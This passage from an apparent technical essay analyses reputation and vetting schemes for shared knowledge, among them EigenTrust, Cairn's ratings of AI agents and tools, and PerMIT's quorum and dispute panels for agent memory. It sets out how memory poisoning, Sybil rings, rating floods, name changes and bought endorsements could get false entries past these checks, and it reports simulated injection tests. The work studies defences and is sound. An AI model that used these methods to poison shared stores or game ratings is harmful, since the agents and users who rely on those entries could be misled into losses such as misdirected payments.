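The system therefore has to treat some accounts differently from the start. One option is for each user to calculate everyone's reputation from that user's own position in the network. Another is to choose a few accounts that the whole network trusts.

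Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, took the second approach. Each user divides one unit of trust among the others, in proportion to the number of good downloads minus bad ones from each, with negative totals counted as zero. The system then passes trust along these links until the scores settle:

$$t^{(k+1)} = (1-a)\,C^{T} t^{(k)} + a\,p$$

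Here $t^{(k)}$ lists each user's trust after round $k$, and $C$ contains the share of trust each user gives to each other user. The list $p$ divides trust among the pre-trusted users only, and $a$ is the share that goes back to them each round.

In an invented example, $a$ is 0.2 and a ring of fake accounts trusts only its own members. Honest users give the ring 5% of their trust because some of its files were good. If the ring holds a share $p_m$ of the starting trust, its final share $m$ satisfies:

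$$m = 0.8\,[\,m + 0.05(1-m)\,] + 0.2\,p_m$$

| Pre-trusted accounts | Ring's share of starting trust | Ring's final share of all trust |
|---|---|---|
| Honest users only | 0% | 17% |
| Four users, one of them in the ring | 25% | 38% |
| All 1,000 accounts, 900 of them fake | 90% | 92% |

When all the pre-trusted users are honest, the ring can't gain by adding more fake accounts and has to win more trust from honest users. But a single bad choice among four pre-trusted users more than doubles the ring's share. Kamvar and colleagues call these users essential, warn that none may belong to a malicious group, and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. They report that EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads in simulations even when 70% of users were working together against it.

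A company can choose its starting points fairly easily, such as the finance team for supplier accounts and the legal team for contract terms. An open network has no obvious equivalent. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a trade-off among resisting Sybils, working without trusted parties and applying to many kinds of contribution.

### Treating newcomers with suspicion

Even if fake accounts carry no extra weight, a contributor with a bad record can return under a new name. eCampusOntario's *Attacks and Defences* describes this practice, called whitewashing, as a drawback of easily replaced pseudonyms, an idea it credits to Friedman and Resnick. Their 2001 paper, *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, models strangers who meet in random pairs, choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and can change their names for free.

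If people in this model trusted every newcomer, a cheat could take a new name after each betrayal, so the community has to treat newcomers worse until they have behaved well for a while. No other arrangement works much better. Most of the harm falls on honest newcomers. The community can reduce it by charging for names, or by having a trusted party give each person one name that they can never replace.

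EigenTrust gives no trust to either newcomers or known cheats, so cheats have no incentive to change names. But this also means users can't tell an unknown account from one with a bad record.

Resnick and Sami's *The Influence Limiter* (2007) offers a more gradual solution for recommender systems. Each account starts with a tiny amount of influence and can earn more only by improving predictions. Suppose the system estimates an 80% chance that Ana will like a book, and a new account with an influence of 0.01 predicts a 0% chance. The system moves its estimate 1% of the way towards zero, to 79.2%.

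Ana then reads the book and likes it. The system's earlier prediction had a squared error of 0.2², or 0.04, and the account's had a squared error of 1. The account's influence falls by the difference between these errors multiplied by its current influence. That reduction is 0.0096, which leaves the account with almost no influence. The system's squared error rose by only about 0.003.

An account loses at least as much influence as the error it adds. If 1,000 fake accounts each start with 0.01 influence, the total error they can add, minus any help they gave earlier, is at most 10. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) also proposes a protocol that limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user. Because the limit applies to each account, the total possible damage still grows with the number of accounts.

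The influence limiter also depends on honest feedback from Ana. A shared memory would get such feedback about a false bank account only after someone had lost money. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, so an attacker could gain influence by correctly reporting a hundred suppliers' opening hours, then use it to plant one false account number.

### How Cairn's scores rise and fade

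Cairn, the community rating service that Chard and colleagues built, lets AI agents rate tools, data sources and other agents. It stores two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, for each of them, and both start at 1. A rating $s$ runs from 0 for harmful to 1 for flawless. Its weight $w$ is 1 if the rater used the tool and 0.5 if the rater only inspected it. Each rating adds $ws$ to $\alpha$ and $w(1-s)$ to $\beta$. Cairn then calculates:

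$$\mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} \qquad c = \frac{n}{n+k} \qquad \text{score} = c\,\mu + (1-c)\tfrac{1}{2}$$

The amount of evidence is $n = \alpha + \beta - 2$, and $\mu$ is the average estimated from it. The confidence, $c$, determines how far the score moves from the neutral value of 0.5. The live service uses $k = 3$.

Evidence also fades. If nobody submits a new rating, the amounts by which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ exceed 1 halve every three days. The table shows what happens to a tool that receives ratings of zero, all with full weight and at about the same time.

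| Evidence | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\mu$ | $c$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| One zero rating | 1 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.458 |
| Five zero ratings | 1 | 6 | 0.143 | 0.625 | 0.277 |
| The same five, three days later | 1 | 3.5 | 0.222 | 0.455 | 0.374 |

In the last row, five units of bad evidence have become 2.5, so the score is $0.455 \times 0.222 + 0.545 \times 0.5$, or about 0.374.

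The formula limits the effect of each rating, but not the effect of one person who submits many. Ten perfect ratings give a tool a score of 0.82. An attacker who adds ten ratings of zero from ten accounts lowers the score to 0.5, the same as a tool that nobody has rated.

Fading lets a service recover after its operator fixes a fault, but it also lets a malicious service recover by waiting, since warnings disappear unless someone repeats them. Changing its name is quicker, because its score immediately rises from 0.277 to 0.5. Cairn reports zero confidence in a newly named service and doesn't recommend it until confidence in it reaches 0.3. But two full-weight ratings are enough to reach that threshold, and an attacker can probably supply both.

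### Simulated attacks on Cairn

Chard and colleagues simulated agents that choose another agent, give it a task and rate the result. They set $k$ to 5 and averaged the results over 100 runs. When all raters were honest, the scores were accurate. The scores of agents that answered correctly only some of the time differed from their true accuracy by 0.017 on average.

Cairn also detected 95% of the camouflaged agents, which answered correctly for a while and then always gave wrong answers. After Cairn identified one, other agents mostly stopped using it and the evidence against it faded. They then tried it again, got more wrong answers and gave it bad ratings. Cairn therefore catches this kind of attacker repeatedly, but there are some new victims each time.

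The scores failed when dishonest raters approached a majority. In one test, attackers gave every other agent a zero. The system wrongly flagged almost no honest agents while attackers were a clear minority, but nearly all of them when the two groups were close to equal in size. The change is sudden because an honest agent's average rating is roughly the share of its raters who are honest. That average is about 0.6 with 40% attackers and 0.4 with 60%, so it drops below a cut-off of 0.5 once attackers outnumber honest raters. Groups that praised their own members caused a similar collapse.

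For a tool with few ratings, the attacker needs to outnumber only the honest agents who have rated it, not the whole community.

The simulations also compared ways of choosing which agent to use. The measure of success, F1, combines the share of liars the system caught with the share of accused agents that were liars. A perfect score is 1.

| How agents choose whom to use | F1 for detecting liars |
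|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| More often if the score is higher | 0.94 |
| Only if the score is at least 0.5 and the confidence at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

The strict filter did so badly because agents stopped using anyone with a low score, so they no longer produced the ratings that would have confirmed who was lying. The missing ratings matter less for liars, since a liar that nobody uses can't mislead anyone, but an honest agent with an unfair score gets no chance to correct it. A supplier that agents avoid because of a false warning would have the same problem. If a shared memory hides disputed entries, its operator could test some of them where a wrong entry can't do damage.

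Agents may also miss warnings that do exist. Chard and colleagues took 894 task descriptions from Cairn's records and searched for the tool or data source the agent had used. The right one appeared in the top five results 34% of the time if its ratings were mostly negative, compared with 72% for the rest. Raters who describe a failure use words less like the original task, so the search matches their descriptions less well. An agent that finds no warning about a tool shouldn't conclude that the tool is safe.

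### PerMIT's quorum and dispute panel

PerMIT requires approval before an agent can read an untrusted entry or use it in a sensitive action. Its community tier lets users rely on one another's approvals. Suppose Dana has checked Holt Packaging's opening hours and wants to share them:

1. Dana approves the entry for her own use, then separately agrees to publish its exact text.
2. Colleagues who need the information see the text at their own confirmation step. Each acceptance counts as an endorsement of that text for one particular tool. An account's first recorded decision on a shared text is the only one that can count towards the quorum.
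3. When a set period ends, PerMIT promotes the entry if it has $N$ endorsements and no unresolved rejection. The endorsements must come from several separate pools of accounts, such as different organisations. Later users can then use the entry without checking it.
4. If someone rejects the entry, promotion stops and the next users who need the entry become a panel. Users who have already made a recorded decision on the text can't take part.
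5. In the tested version, the panel has up to 31 members. Twenty acceptances clear the entry, and 12 rejections remove it. These thresholds add up to 32, one more than the number of members, so a full panel always reaches exactly one of them.

A disputed entry stays visible with a warning, and users can still approve it for themselves. If one rejection deleted an entry, an attacker could remove all useful knowledge from the store by rejecting every entry.

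### The bound on promoting poison

Jiang and colleagues prove that the chance of a poisoned entry being promoted in any one attempt is at most:

$$(1-q_{\text{pre}})^{N-f} + \sum_{h=m-f_s}^{k-f_s} \binom{k-f_s}{h}(1-q_{\text{pan}})^{h}\,q_{\text{pan}}^{\,k-f_s-h}$$

The attacker controls $f$ accounts, of which $f_s$ can sit on panels. An honest user who sees the poisoned entry rejects it with probability at least $q_{\text{pre}}$ before a dispute and at least $q_{\text{pan}}$ on a panel. The panel has $k$ members and clears the entry after $m$ acceptances, $h$ of which come from honest members.

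The part before the plus sign covers promotion without a dispute. The attacker's accounts supply $f$ endorsements, and the other $N-f$ must come from honest users who all miss the poison, because a single rejection would start a dispute. The sum is the chance that a panel wrongly clears the entry.

Jiang and colleagues use a quorum of 10, two attacker accounts (one of them eligible for panels), and honest users who catch the poison 60% of the time. The chance of promotion without a dispute is then at most 0.4⁸, or 0.07%, and the panel adds 0.83%, for a total of 0.896%. Because most of this comes from the panel, raising the quorum to 20 would lower the total only to about 0.83%.

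The quorum's protection depends heavily on how many accounts the attacker has:

| Attacker's accounts, $f$ | Honest users who must miss the poison | Bound on promotion without a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.07% |
| 5 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 16% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% |

When the attacker controls $N$ eligible accounts, the exponent $N-f$ is zero, so the bound is 100% however careful the honest users are. Somebody might still notice the poison and reject it in time, but the theorem no longer guarantees this. The pool rule makes the attack somewhat harder. With two pools and a quorum of 10, at most five endorsements from each pool count, so the attacker needs accounts in both.

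The number $f$ includes every account the attacker ever controls, including any they later lose, because old endorsements stay on record. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if anyone can open accounts freely, "no finite $f$ exists". Douceur's result therefore applies to PerMIT too, and its guarantee is only as reliable as the organisation that issues the accounts.

The 0.896% is also the chance for each attempt. If an attacker submitted 100 different poisoned texts, each with that same independent chance, and nothing else stopped them, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. PerMIT limits how often an account can submit entries and penalises publishers whose entries a panel removes, which should make such a campaign slower and harder.

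### Simulated and correlated reviewers

Jiang and colleagues simulated five billion attempts to promote a poisoned entry. They tried nine strategies, including one that stops showing the entry to users after the first rejection, and none exceeded the bound.

The simulations are good evidence for the dispute process. Without it, a poisoned entry became almost certain to be promoted as more people saw it. If 100 honest users see the entry and 60 reject it, the 40 who approve it are still far more than a quorum of 10. Counting only approvals, as star counts on software projects do, would therefore favour whatever reaches the most people.

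In a simulated community of 120 users and 122 entries, sharing approvals also reduced the number of entries each user had to approve by 2.36, or 38%. Increasing the quorum from 3 to 14 added only 0.64 approvals per user. The larger quorum lowered the bound from about 61% to about 1%, assuming ordinary users caught poison 40% of the time and panel members 60%.

But the researchers chose these detection rates, so the simulations don't show whether real reviewers would achieve them. People are much less likely to recognise a false account number they can't check than a harmful instruction, which they may well notice 60% of the time. If honest reviewers caught only 10% of poisoned entries, the bound would be above 100% and guarantee nothing.

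Reviewers' mistakes also have to be reasonably independent. When Jiang and colleagues made the simulated reviewers' decisions more alike, the risks of promoting poison and of removing good entries both rose. Suppose that, for one poisoned entry in ten, all reviewers make the same decision, and the shared decision is wrong 40% of the time. The chance that eight honest reviewers all approve the poison is $0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.4^8$, or about 4%. That is roughly 60 times the chance with fully independent reviewers, although each reviewer is as accurate as before.

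Agents that run the same language model seem especially likely to share mistakes, because a text that fools one copy should often fool the others. Jiang and colleagues recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users. This should help, but different models can also agree for the wrong reasons.

Chard and colleagues' study of Moltbook shows how hard it is to detect shared bias. A language model rated comments by 5,000 agents on the social network, and its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with those of a second model that rated some of the same comments. The first model's scores had almost no correlation with the agents' popularity on the site, which suggests that popularity is a poor substitute for review. But without an independent measure of quality, nobody can tell how much of the agreement between the models came from good judgement and how much from shared bias.

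People can share mistakes as well. If ten people in an accounts department all relied on the same forged email, their endorsements would meet the quorum but rest on one piece of evidence.

### PerMIT with live agents

Jiang and colleagues also had communities of 12, 24, 60 or 90 language-model agents build a shared store while handling simulated customer support for a telecoms company. The agents wrote down what they had learned, checked it for safety and private information, and reviewed one another's entries. The researchers then submitted 12 entries containing direct memory-injection attacks, and none became community-confirmed.

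This evidence is encouraging but limited. None of the 12 attempts succeeded, but even if they were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 22%. The attacks were direct injections, which are easier to recognise than a plausible false fact, and the researchers did not adapt them to the reviewers. The test also measured only whether entries were promoted, so an individual agent could have accepted an injected entry for its own use without affecting the result.

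Each community used one model family for every role, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Entries may also have been hard to promote in the smallest communities. The agents worked one after another, so in a community of 12, only entries from the first two agents could have reached ten later reviewers.

The researchers also measured whether the shared knowledge helped new agents. The table shows the new agents' average scores, out of 1, on 24 support tasks. Each task was attempted twice using the stores built by 90 agents.

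| Model | No shared knowledge | Unfiltered sharing | PerMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| GLM-5 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Unfiltered sharing had the highest average with all three models, so vetting may have held back some useful entries. With Claude, for example, the unfiltered store held 71 entries and PerMIT's held 48. The comparison is only a rough guide to how much vetting lowers the average, because the stores differed in other ways and the researchers did not test the gap statistically. The comparison also included no attackers, whose entries an unfiltered store would accept.

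In a similar test on banking support, PerMIT's shared knowledge made no detectable difference. The agents could already find the information they needed in the bank's documents. A company in the bank's position would take on the risks of shared memory for little benefit.

### Rating a source and approving a text

Cairn rates a source, while PerMIT's users approve an exact text. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025), a survey of trust systems, found that most of them assess how participants behave and overlook the quality of the data they share.

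A source's rating is useful because it applies to information nobody has checked yet. If Holt's website has been reliable for years, an agent has some reason to believe today's notice about a late delivery. But an attacker who takes over the website also takes over its reputation. If the site has 20 recent perfect ratings, it takes 20 zero ratings to bring its Cairn score down to 0.5, ignoring any fading. By then, 20 agents may have used the false information.

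Approving exact text prevents this, because a new account number is a new text and needs a new set of endorsements. A long record of good entries doesn't reduce the number required, so a camouflaged attacker gains less than in a system that gives trusted contributors more weight. But genuine changes are slow too. If Holt corrects one digit, the corrected entry needs all its endorsements again.

An approved text can also become dangerous without changing. If an entry tells agents to use the account number on Holt's payment page, someone can change which account they use by altering the page. Two approved entries can be harmful together, like the pair of notes about Holt's Leeds office. Jiang and colleagues suggest having someone review related entries together and asking users to endorse the combined version, but they haven't tested this.

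A system could combine the two methods by using a source's rating to decide how carefully to check its entries. A well-rated source might need three endorsements for a change to its opening hours, while a new source might need ten. Bank account numbers should still need a separate check, whatever the source's rating.

### The price of a quorum

Identity checks don't stop people from selling their approval. The Amazon sellers recruited real customers, at a cost of about $19 per review in the earlier example. At that price, ten endorsements would cost less than $200, and one misdirected invoice could easily be worth more. Employees would probably want more money because they could lose their jobs, but an attacker who steals their passwords doesn't have to pay them.

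An operator can make this harder by choosing some reviewers at random, so that an attacker doesn't know whose approval to buy. PerMIT's reviewers are instead whichever users need the entry. That spares people from reviewing entries they have no use for, but it also lets an attacker choose an entry that their own accounts will be the first to request.
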